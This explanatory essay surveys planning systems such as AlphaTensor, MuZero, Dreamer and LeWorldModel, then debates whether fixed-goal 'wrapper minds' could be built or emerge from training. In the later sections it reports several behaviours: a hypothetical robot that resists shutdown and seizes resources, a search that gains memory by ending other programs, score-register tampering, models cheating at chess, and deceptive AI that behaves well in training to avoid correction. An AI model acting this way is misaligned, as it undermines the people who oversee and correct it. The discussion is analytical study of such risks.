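The usual way of multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven. Two 4×4 matrices can be split into 2×2 blocks, and using his method on the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor's game starts from a three-dimensional table of numbers that represents the calculation. Each move subtracts a term that stands for one multiplication, and the game ends when every entry is zero. Every move loses a point, so the best game gives the algorithm with the fewest multiplications. In arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 for this case.

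AlphaTensor's task has every advantage on the list except a small number of possible moves. Most of the interesting cases have more than 10^12 moves at each step, so the search looks only at a sample that the network proposes. Although breaking a table down into terms is hard, building one from random terms is easy, so Fawzi and colleagues could generate as many examples with known answers as they wanted. Training on these together with AlphaTensor's own games worked much better than training on either alone.

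AlphaDev's reward combines correctness and speed. To test a program that sorts three numbers, the game runs it on every ordering of the numbers and compares the output with the correct order. AlphaDev's program for three numbers has 17 instructions, against 18 in the best human version, and its program for five has 42 against 46. The widely used LLVM project has since added AlphaDev's routines to its standard C++ library.

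Measuring speed took more care than measuring correctness. Programs with fewer instructions are usually faster, but not always when they can branch, so an agent rewarded for short programs may produce slow ones. For programs that can branch, Mankowitz and colleagues therefore used running times measured on 100 machines as the reward. The resulting programs took 4 to 6 per cent less time than the human-written ones on lists of up to three, four or five numbers.

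AlphaProof's moves are lines of text, so it also has to sample them. Some steps split a proof into parts that must all be proved. If one part needs three more steps and the other seven, the position is worth −7, the value of the longer part, rather than the total of −10. This encourages AlphaProof to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

AlphaProof also had no natural starting position. Self-play in chess reaches every other position from the same starting one, but proofs in number theory and algebra have no common beginning. Hubert and colleagues therefore used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical writing into some 80 million Lean statements. Even a bad translation was useful for training, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

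At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 points out of 42, the level of a silver medal. On past Olympiad problems, AlphaProof solved 33.2 per cent with two minutes of search on one TPU and 43.7 per cent with 12 hours. It solved 58.3 per cent after training for 500 TPU-days on variations of each problem, which took a thousand times as much computation as the 12-hour search.

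Lean guarantees that a proof is correct, but not that the formal statement means what a person intended. For the Olympiad, experts translated the five problems into Lean by hand. Lean also gives AlphaProof no signal about which theorems are worth proving, and Hubert and colleagues name mathematical taste as an open problem.

### Video compression with MuZero

No exact model of this kind exists for video compression. A program that compresses a video gives each frame a number from 0 to 255 that controls how much detail it discards. Lower numbers give a better picture but use more data, and data used on a quiet opening scene is not available for later action. The program aims for the best picture within a size limit. No simple equation predicts the effect of each choice, so Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*,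 had MuZero learn a model of the process. MuZero ran 200 search simulations per frame to generate its training data.

What the task lacked was a clear result. Some videos are much harder to compress than others, so a given quality may be excellent for one and poor for another. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for going over the limit, but the right size for the penalty also varies from video to video, and this approach worked badly. Mandhane and colleagues made the program compete with its own record instead. For each video and size limit, they kept running averages of the quality and size it had achieved, and scored a new attempt by two rules:

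- If the new attempt and the record both keep within the limit, the attempt earns +1 for better quality and −1 for worse.
- Otherwise it earns +1 for going over the limit by less than the record and −1 for going over by more.

Suppose the limit is 500 kilobits a second and the record is 510. An attempt at 504 earns +1 even if its picture is worse. The record improves with the program, so the same attempt can win early in training and lose later.

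Mandhane and colleagues tested the program on 3,062 five-second clips. At the same quality, its files were on average 6.28 per cent smaller than the standard software's. At 30 frames a second, a clip requires about 150 choices from 256 options, so the task is close to Go in size. The program could also compress the same videos as often as it needed. The test therefore shows that MuZero's design works without written rules, but in a task that otherwise resembles a board game.

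### Dreamer: a learned model without a search

A tree search has to consult its model many times before every action. Dreamer, a series of programs by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, consults its learned model only during training. The third version, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe, has a world model, a critic that estimates future reward, and an actor that chooses actions. Training repeats four steps:

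1. The actor plays, and the program stores what happened.
2. The world model learns to predict the next internal state, the reward and whether the episode continues. It also learns to redraw the input, such as a video frame, from its internal state. MuZero's training has no such requirement, so Dreamer's model has to keep more information.
3. Starting from stored moments, the actor and the world model generate imagined sequences of up to 16 steps.
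4. The critic learns to predict the total reward, and the actor shifts towards actions that turned out better than the critic expected.

When it plays, the program samples an action from the actor without looking ahead. In Millidge's terms, this is amortised optimisation, with the world model supplying the training data. It also fits the finding by Hamrick and colleagues that MuZero's search helps mostly during training.

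Dreamer used the same settings for more than 150 tasks and did better than specialised programs. It was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples or a planned sequence of easier lessons. Minecraft lacks several advantages of board games, since the player sees only part of the world and must do many things in the right order to get a diamond. As with board games, though, Dreamer could play as often as it needed.

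In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) removed that advantage as well. Their program, Dreamer 4, learned from recordings and never played the real game in training. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey since extended to cover the program, the recordings were 2,500 hours of people playing Minecraft. Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players, and finally improved its policy inside the learned model. It obtained diamonds, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

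Dreamer 4 keeps its world model separate from its tasks. The part of the network that predicts the next frame receives the actions but never the current task, so that the task doesn't influence its predictions. The reward estimate and the policy do receive the task, and the same world model serves every task. In the last stage of training, a penalty keeps the policy close to one trained to imitate people. MuZero's policy prior similarly keeps the search on moves for which its model is accurate.

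### LeCun's architecture

In a 2022 position paper, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an agent that plans at the moment it acts. A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts the results of possible actions, and an actor searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. The cost has two parts. People build in an *intrinsic cost*, comparable to pain or hunger, which training cannot change, and a critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The actor can also train a policy to reproduce the planner's results, so the agent doesn't have to plan every familiar action.

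Since then, researchers have worked mainly on the world model and the planner. LeCun's preferred world model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a compact representation of the next observation instead of the picture. The network can fail by giving every observation the same representation, which makes its predictions perfect but useless. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with a second training term that pushes the representations to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution. The model trains on recorded pictures and actions, without rewards.

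To plan, the program needs a picture of the goal, such as a block in its target place:

1. It turns the current picture and the goal picture into representations, z₁ and z_g.
2. It samples many random sequences of actions and uses the model to predict the representation ẑ_H that each would lead to after H steps.
3. It scores each sequence by the squared distance C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖², where lower is better.
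4. It samples new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats this until the plan settles.
5. It carries out the first few actions, looks again and makes a new plan.

The last step is there because prediction errors build up over long sequences. Unlike LeCun's proposal, LeWorldModel has no built-in cost function that stays the same from task to task. Instead, the person who supplies the goal picture sets the goal, and a new picture changes it without retraining.

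Distance between representations can also be a poor guide. If a robot stands next to a wall and its goal is just on the other side, pictures of the two positions may have similar representations even though the way round is long. In *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), another group that includes LeCun, say that the ability of these models to support planning "remains limited". They trained the representations so that the distance between two of them approximates how hard it is to get from one state to the other, which makes the distance a learned value function. This significantly improved planning on simple control tasks.

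LeWorldModel has only 15 million parameters, and one graphics processor can train it in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than a comparable method built on a large vision network. The test tasks were simple, such as pushing a block or moving between two rooms, but other researchers have begun to use the model, and *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) applies it to robot planning. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now leads work on world models at a new company, AMI Labs. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), the company has $1.03 billion in funding, but research that people around LeCun published in May showed that current models are still brittle.

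### Why planning is harder in a large, uncertain world

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* gives four reasons why explicit planning does well in board games and struggles elsewhere:

- *There are too many states and actions.* With 10^12 possible moves, as in AlphaTensor's game, looking at every line two moves deep would take 10^24 evaluations.
- *Results are partly random.* If each action can turn out in three ways, a single plan of ten actions has 3^10 = 59,049 possible courses.
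- *The agent does not see everything.* It has to plan over what might be true. Ten unknown yes-or-no facts already allow 1,024 different situations, and a good plan has to allow for all the likely ones.
- *Actions can be continuous.* A robot arm can turn through any angle, so a tree search has no list of moves to branch on. Millidge suspects that this is a matter of finding the right algorithm and not a basic obstacle.

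Millidge also thought that planning was catching up, usually by starting from a learned policy or value function. Later work partly supports this. Sampling made search possible in AlphaTensor's game and among AlphaProof's lines of text. LeWorldModel plans with continuous actions by sampling whole sequences instead of building a tree. Predicting representations has also made planning faster. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that one model that does this, V-JEPA 2-AC, takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a comparable method that generates pictures takes about four minutes.

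Sixteen seconds is still slow for a robot that has to react to a moving world. Oh lists planning over long periods among the major unsolved problems for world models. Dreamer 4 did not plan at play time in its search for diamonds, the longest task described here.

### A language model inside a tree search

A language model can replace several parts of AlphaZero at once, serving as game model, move generator and evaluator. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters on games written out as text. Given a position and a move, it writes the next position, the legal moves and an estimate of each move's chance of winning. For chess, the estimates in its training data came from Stockfish.

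In the first version, called external search, an ordinary program runs a Monte Carlo tree search and calls the language model at each new position. The search takes its prior from the model's win estimates. The model also keeps track of the board and of when the game ends, so the search needs no chess program to supply the rules. If the model's output does not fit the required format, the search gives that position a score of minus infinity and avoids it. Such errors were rare, and even on randomly generated boards unlike any real game, the model wrote the next position correctly 99.6 per cent of the time.

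The language model had an estimated chess rating of 2,923 without search, 2,988 with 100 simulations per move, and 3,209 with 2,000. The strongest Stockfish setting in the test had 3,474. These ratings are only a rough guide because they are based on Stockfish's results in fast chess, which the language model is too slow to play.

In the second version, internal search, the model writes out the search itself, without a separate search program. Schultz and colleagues trained it on minimax trees written as text with Stockfish's scores. The prompt sets the tree's depth and width, and the model writes out the moves, positions and scores, works back to the best move and plays it. In one position, the model's first choice did not win, but after writing out the lines one step further, it found the only winning move. The model played better when it could write longer text.

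Both versions relied on the advantages of board games, including strong programs to label the training positions. Schultz and colleagues say it remains an open question how to design a good value function for general conversation, which has no final score and no equivalent of Stockfish to label training examples.

### How current language-model agents choose actions

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had tried Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of search AlphaZero uses, without success while developing its reasoning model R1. There were far more possible texts than lines of play in chess, and the company could not train a reliable value model to guide the search. R1 instead learned by reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Hubert and colleagues describe R1 and OpenAI's o1 as evidence that more reinforcement learning, and more computation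 when answering, improve a language model's reasoning.

This recipe is closer to Dreamer's than to AlphaZero's. *Reinforcement Learning* compares it directly to Dreamer's, since both first train a large network to predict recorded data and then improve a policy on sequences that a model generates. In a language model, however, the policy and the world model are the same network.

These papers do not show how the leading agents of 2026 work. A developer could use a learned value function during training and drop it afterwards, or run a search over several drafts, without either being visible in the agent's answers. It is therefore an open question whether any of these agents combines an explicit learned value function with a tree search.

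An agent can also look ahead without a search program. Millidge regards a language model's written reasoning as a basic form of direct optimisation, and the internal-search experiment shows that such text can contain a complete search. The network that proposes the moves then also writes their scores in the text, so no separate component holds them. Schultz and colleagues could read the scores because they had fixed the format in advance, but an ordinary agent may compare options in its reasoning without scoring them.

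## Do these programs show that a wrapper mind can be built from learned parts?

Writers on the dangers of intelligent machines have used game-playing programs as examples since at least 1960. A chess program has a clear goal, whereas nobody can yet identify the goal of a language-model agent. But these writers have used the programs to make different points, few of which bear on whether engineers could build a fixed-goal agent from learned parts.

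### Game players as examples

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, took the victories of IBM's checkers machines over their own programmer as a sign that learning machines are not fully under the control of the people who make them. He then considered a machine that learned to fight a "push-button" war. Its makers would have to train it on war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning those games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country. Wiener wrote that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want.

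The machine in Wiener's example has the same structure as Samuel's checkers program, in which learning adjusts the play and people decide what counts as winning. The danger comes from a badly chosen rule and from the machine's speed, since it may do damage before anyone understands what it is doing. The example does not require the machine to protect its purpose.

The imaginary chess robot in Steve Omohundro's March 2008 talk (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*) does protect its goal. Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that unless its designers took great care, the robot would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. Being switched off would be one of the worst outcomes by its own values, because it could play no more chess. It would guard its utility function for the same reason, since a robot with a different goal would play less chess. Omohundro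 allowed a few odd exceptions, such as an agent that adopts a taste for revenge to deter attackers. He thought the argument applied to neural networks as much as to any other design, provided that the system takes the actions in the world most likely to achieve its goal.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), observed that someone who cannot guess Kasparov's next move can still predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving to the airport through an unfamiliar city cannot predict any of the turns but can be confident of arriving. Both predictions rely on knowing the other person's goal and competence. Yudkowsky claims to know Kasparov's goal only "within the confines of the chess board".

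Arbital's short entry on Deep Blue places the machine under the same idea, that nobody can predict the exact actions of an agent smarter than themselves. A commentary on AlphaGo from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, describes the program's utility function as "win the game". People had expected a strong player to build visible territory early, but AlphaGo did not, because it was not maximising territory. The abstract of *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), uses chess programs only as a measure of strength, claiming that superintelligent machines would beat humanity as easily as modern chess programs beat the best human players.

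Omohundro's robot is the only one of these game players that applies a fixed goal to the whole world, and nobody has built it. Kasparov, Deep Blue and AlphaGo show that a strong player's goal is a good predictor of how a game will end. Without a further argument, the real programs don't show that people could build something like the robot.

### The argument in premises

The argument might run as follows:

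1. AlphaZero and MuZero each have a fixed goal, a model that predicts the results of actions, and a search that picks actions by the goal.
2. Both learned their policy and their value function, and MuZero also learned its model.
3. Nothing essential in this design depends on the task being a game.
4. An agent with a fixed goal, a model and a search that picks actions by the goal is a wrapper mind, provided that the search is its outermost process and nothing inside the agent can change the goal.

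Therefore, people can build wrapper minds from learned parts, and not only for games.

The last premise is close to nostalgebraist's definition. The other three are claims about the programs, and each is true only with some qualification.

### A goal that covers only a board

If nostalgebraist's chess-playing paperclip maker contained AlphaZero, the search would run exactly as before, but winning would be a sub-goal. Whether the search is an outermost process therefore depends on what surrounds it, not on its code. On its own, AlphaZero has a fixed top-level goal, although a learned value function and policy prior also influence its moves.

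nostalgebraist's definition also gives the outer process a job that AlphaZero's search does not have, which is to decide which abilities to use and how. AlphaZero has one ability, and every simulation calls the network in the same way. Omohundro noticed what changes when there are two. If a chess player also has to play checkers, it needs some way of weighing one against the other, and in Omohundro's account a utility function does this weighing. Neither AlphaZero nor MuZero faces such a choice, because a separate copy learned each game.

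If AlphaZero is a wrapper mind for chess, one might also expect it to behave a little like Omohundro's robot. In an online discussion of Omohundro's argument, one commenter pointed out that chess and Go programs had become superhuman without, for example, shutting down other programs on the same computer to get more resources. Another commenter replied that a tree search could learn to do this without any representation of the other programs:

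1. The search tree grows until the computer runs out of memory.
2. The operating system frees some memory by ending a program, which may not be the one playing chess.
3. The search can now build a larger tree, so it plays better.
4. Training reinforces whatever came before the improvement, such as examining many different moves early in the game.

The commenter granted that AlphaZero's network might not be able to detect the benefit, depending on how the program builds its tree. The story is hypothetical, and it assumes that a programmer set no proper limit on memory. But it shows that training can reward effects outside the board even though the goal and the model cover only chess. The program is very different from Omohundro's robot, because it never plans to take the memory and would do nothing to stop someone from adding a limit.

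The robot's dangerous behaviour depends on having a model that includes its own off switch. A fixed goal and a search do not provide such a model, so an agent can have the structure of a wrapper mind without the behaviour that makes people worry about wrapper minds.

### Learned abilities in a written frame

People wrote AlphaZero's search and the rule for winning, and training supplied the rest, so the program is a hybrid of design and training. In another online discussion, a commenter objected that almost every machine-learning system would count as a hybrid by this standard. For example, OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, learned with a training algorithm that people had designed. Someone who replied accepted the objection and suggested that only biological evolution is free of design at every level.

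A more useful distinction is between what runs during training and what runs when the program acts. OpenAI Five's training algorithm did not run once a finished network was playing, but AlphaZero still runs its search and the rule that scores finished games at every move. AlphaZero's policy network, playing without search, is more like OpenAI Five.

The hybrid design doesn't count against the claim that people can *build* a wrapper mind, since engineers who wanted a fixed goal would have good reason to write it by hand. But it limits what "from learned parts" can mean, because AlphaZero learned its abilities, while people wrote its goal and outer loop. With Leela's policy network and the Sokoban network, training produced the whole player. Researchers found representations of later moves and plans in these networks, but did not isolate a goal that the rest of the network served.

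Of the two programs, MuZero is the better example of an agent made of learned parts, but it is a worse example of an agent with a fixed goal because its search compares only predictions and so maximises a network's estimate of the score. The table compares both programs with an agent that would act in the wider world.

| Part of a wrapper mind | AlphaZero | MuZero | Agent in the world at large |
|---|---|---|---|
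| Outermost loop | Written | Written | Could be written |
| Model of what actions lead to | Written | Learned | Learned |
| Score when a line of play ends | Written | Learned | Hard to write for most goals |
| Score for unfinished lines | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| Choice among different abilities | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

### What a game supplies

The score is the hardest entry in the last column. Millidge bases his case against wrapper minds on this difficulty and explains why scoring is easy in a game.

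A hand-written utility function for noughts and crosses reads nine squares and checks eight lines. It works because the squares mean the same thing throughout every game. Millidge asks what the corresponding function would read if the goal were to fill the universe with paperclips, and considers two possibilities:

- *The agent's observations.* The designers would have to know what a universe full of paperclips looks like through the agent's sensors. The agent would also score only the paperclips it could see at the moment, so it would lose points by looking away to make more of them. If it added a new sensor, or one broke, the function would stop working.
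- *The agent's internal estimate of the state of the world.* This can include paperclips that are out of sight. But as the agent learns, it may come to represent the world in a new way, while the function goes on reading the old format. The designers would also need to know in advance how a mind more capable than their own will represent things.

MuZero has a small version of this problem. A rule that checks for three in a row can't be applied to its hidden states, so its search has to rely on learned predictions even in games with well-known rules.

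Millidge infers that the agents people actually build will not be wrapper minds, because their utility functions will be learned and experience will be able to change them. But a utility function can be learned and then frozen. MuZero's weights stop changing when its training stops, and from then on its way of predicting the score is as fixed as a hand-written rule. If an agent keeps learning and its model changes while its utility function stays frozen, the function's inputs no longer represent what they did before. If the utility function also keeps learning, new experience can alter the goal. Freezing the whole agent avoids both problems, but the agent then cannot learn anything new.

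Millidge does not claim to prove that wrapper minds are impossible, and grants that someone could build one around a badly specified utility function. Under nostalgebraist's definition, a wrapper mind's goal need not be one that anybody wanted. Millidge's argument is therefore stronger against building a wrapper mind for a chosen goal, such as making paperclips, than against building one at all.

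LeWorldModel, which plans towards a goal picture, is close to a small example of a wrapper mind outside board games. If its goal picture never changed, it would have a hand-written loop, a fixed goal and a learned model. It would also be harmless, because it can do only simple tasks such as pushing a block. Whether a much more capable agent of this kind would still be competent depends partly on how often its planner chose plans that scored well only because of errors in the learned score.

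A player also can't change a game's score except by playing. Omohundro's robot might have an internal register that counts the games it has won. If its utility were the number in the register, the easiest way to raise it would be to add to the register without playing. Omohundro's remedy is to define the utility in terms of what should happen in the world, which again raises Millidge's question of how to write such a function. AlphaZero never needed the remedy, since none of its moves can tamper with the score. General-purpose models have a wider choice of actions, and *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reported that some of them cheated to win when researchers set them against Stockfish.

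### A goal taken from inside a learned model

One reply to Millidge is to let the agent learn its concepts first and then write the goal in terms of them. Jacob Cannell, who has proposed developing and testing AI agents inside sealed simulations, described a way to do this. A critic had said that nobody knows how to make an agent with a clear utility function module, and Cannell answered with a recipe for an agent that makes as many diamond tools as possible in Minecraft:

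1. Train the world model of a MuZero-like agent until it matches the game.
2. Find where the model represents diamond tools, and write a simple function that counts them.
3. Train the whole agent with this function in place of the usual score.

The critic doubted that the concept found in step 2 would keep giving correct scores as the agent from step 3 became much more intelligent. Cannell replied that step 1 produces a working copy of Minecraft's rules, not an agent. A diamond tool is precisely defined in that copy, and the counting function is written by hand, so learning can't corrupt it.

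The critic also argued that an agent able to transform the real world would have to learn new subjects on its own, and that a concept taken from an earlier model might not cover what it discovered. Cannell accepted that each new environment would mean repeating the steps. The critic further distinguished a training signal from a utility function. Changing the signal will affect a trained agent's goals somehow, but it does not write a goal into the agent, and the critic expected this difference to matter a great deal in a very intelligent system.

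MuZero makes the first step look harder than it sounds. It doesn't train its model to represent diamond tools unless they affect the score, so the makers would need another training method for the model. Dreamer's method is closer to what Cannell needs, because it requires the model to reconstruct what the player sees. Scientific American says Dreamer's world model is still not an exact replica of its surroundings, which lets the agent try things out with less computation than the game itself would need. Cannell thought imperfect models were good enough, since people and existing AI agents manage with them.

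Each side is partly right about training signals and utility functions. In Cannell's design, the search compares numbers from the function that counts diamond tools, so that function is more than a training signal. But a search that stops before any tool exists needs a learned estimate of how many will follow. Cannell treats such estimates, and a learned policy, as optional aids to efficiency, which they would be with unlimited computation. But MuZero's search collapsed without its policy prior, so a working version of his design would probably depend on parts that training had fitted to diamond tools.

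Cannell also argued that errors in the model and in planning need not push an agent towards some other goal. This seems right if it means that random errors do not add up to a coherent alternative goal. But they could still do harm, because a planner favours plans whose results the model overrates, and an agent might spend its time in situations that the model wrongly represents as rich in diamond tools.

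If the recipe worked, it would extend the argument from board games to a simulated world with many kinds of objects and a very long chain of steps. It would not extend it to the physical world, which has no list of item types. Cannell's answer is to repeat the steps for every new environment, but then the goal would stay the same only because people kept reinstalling it, whereas a wrapper mind's own structure keeps its goal in place while it learns.

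### Would training produce a fixed goal?

Everything so far concerns what engineers could build on purpose, but nostalgebraist mainly asked why anyone should expect a fixed goal to emerge from training, when human beings gained their abilities so quickly with goals that change.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered by describing what he takes to be Yudkowsky's view. An AI's goals start out unstable. Some process then makes them more stable, perhaps the agent modifying itself or training favouring some internal goals over others, because a system with steady aims has more influence over the future. Bensinger gives the example of Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. If human Alice keeps turning a switch on and werewolf Alice keeps turning it off, both waste their effort, and both would prefer a permanent goal, although they disagree about whose. Human Alice might find a cure or chain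 the werewolf up, or the two might agree to become a single agent that pursues a compromise, and any of these would make the goal more stable.

Chess makes it plausible that a stable goal makes an agent more powerful, since a program that switched every ten moves between trying to win and trying to lose would do badly at both. But these two goals are exact opposites, and most changes of goal are milder. One critic of Bensinger's argument doubted that stability generally makes an agent more powerful, and thought this might be the crux of the disagreement. Game programs can't show how much stability helps, because their programmers held the scoring fixed throughout training.

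Vladimir Nesov, commenting on nostalgebraist's essay, distinguished the claim that advanced AI systems will be wrapper minds from the claim that they will eventually build them. The reason given for the second claim is that wrapper minds would be the most efficient way to manage the universe's resources, and anything less efficient would waste an enormous amount of value. The second claim can be true even if the first is false, and Nesov thought the danger probably begins with systems that are not wrapper minds. He was setting out standard reasons for both claims and did not commit himself to all of them.

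Alex Turner, an AI researcher who thinks wrapper minds are extremely unlikely to arise, replied that the standard reasons for expecting them are hardly evidence. He asked why consistent decisions would require a wrapper mind, and what was supposed to create the pressure towards one. As far as he knew, nobody had observed a trained network with a single goal that operated in every situation, and he offered to bet on what researchers would find inside future networks. Turner thinks values depend on context. For example, a parent may claim to love their child unconditionally, but then realise that the love would not survive a machine turning the parent's brain into Napoleon's.

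Quintin Pope thinks of a learning system as having many values, each active in some situations, and expects the mix to shift as the system meets new situations. Existing values can even give the system a reason to adopt a new one. Someone whose values are not to steal, not to kill and to be kind has little to go on when choosing between charities, and might adopt classical utilitarianism, the view that one should bring about the greatest total happiness. But utilitarianism also applies to stealing and killing, where it will sometimes conflict with the older values. The person then modifies the new value, restricts it to certain questions or rejects it. Pope thinks that most systems capable of acquiring values would go through something like this.

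Pope and Bensinger agree that a sufficiently intelligent system made of many values would settle on a joint policy that looks from the outside like the pursuit of a single utility function. They differ in that Pope expects a negotiated balance among all the values, not a collapse into something narrow like paperclips. In a comment on nostalgebraist's essay, interstice similarly suggested that a mature civilisation might act as a wrapper mind would, although nothing inside it resembled one. Physicists can likewise describe an object's motion either by the forces on it at each moment or by a rule about its whole path, and the two descriptions agree.

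An agent can behave stably without maximising anything. One that is content with any result above some threshold, which economists call a satisficer, can also be consistent in the sense of not wanting to change itself. An agent without a fixed goal is not necessarily safe. One participant in the discussion argued that a mind whose aims kept shifting would still seek most of the things that are useful for almost any goal, such as resources, and that people discuss fixed goals largely because they are simpler to reason about. Donald Hobson made a similar point in a comment on nostalgebraist's essay, saying that a nuclear bomb with a perfectly symmetrical core is much easier to analyse than a lopsided one but probably about as dangerous.

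The networks researchers have examined fit Turner's and Pope's picture slightly better. The preference for safe moves that overrode Leela's look-ahead works in ordinary positions but fails in unusual ones. Ordinary training also left small AlphaZero copies with policies and values that contradicted each other. But these networks could not modify themselves, and they trained on a single game with a single way of scoring it. The process Bensinger describes had little opportunity to operate, so its absence here is weak evidence about agents that reason about their own goals.

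### Goals as separate parts of a network

Bensinger treats goals as things inside a system that can compete with each other. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, and Quintin Pope challenged this view in 2024. They contrasted "goal realism", the view that a goal is a distinct thing inside an agent that drives its behaviour, with "goal reductionism", the view that goals are a way of describing patterns in behaviour.

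Belrose and Pope criticised a counting argument about deceptive AI. According to this argument, an AI with any of many different goals could behave well during training, since it might do so simply to avoid correction. Its makers would want only a few of these goals, so training will probably produce one of the others. They objected that this assumes training puts a goal into a slot in the network. If training shapes behaviour without filling any slot, counting the possible goals doesn't help predict the result. They also argued that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that trained networks usually fail on new data, because far more of the networks that fit the training data would fail on new data than succeed.

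Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that one should count the programs that could produce each behaviour, not the behaviours themselves. Suppose that programs are 100 bits long. If a general rule takes 30 bits, the other 70 can be anything, so 2^70 programs follow the rule. If memorising the data takes 80 bits, only 2^20 programs do that. This count correctly favours networks that generalise. Applied to goals, it depends on how many bits a network needs to store each goal, so the dispute returns to what a goal inside a network consists of.

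Another answer to Belrose and Pope is that arguments about dangerous AI do not depend on an AI having a goal slot. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had pointed out before their essay that such arguments require only that treating an AI as if it had goals will predict its behaviour well. People predict each other this way without knowing how brains store goals. But this answer weakens the analogy with AlphaZero, whose goal people can locate and edit in the training code. A program with a written rule for winning would be poor evidence about an agent with no separable goal, though such an agent might still be dangerous.

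The game programs offer some evidence for both sides. AlphaZero's training procedure has a slot for the goal, filled by the rule for winning, but its trained network has no comparable slot, as the attempt to make it play to lose showed.

There is also some evidence that combining functions helps training, since AlphaGo Zero played better once Silver and colleagues merged its policy and value networks. Neither network was a goal, so this is only indirect evidence that keeping parts separate hurts performance. Engineers can still accept any loss, as Dreamer 4's designers did when they separated its world model from its tasks.
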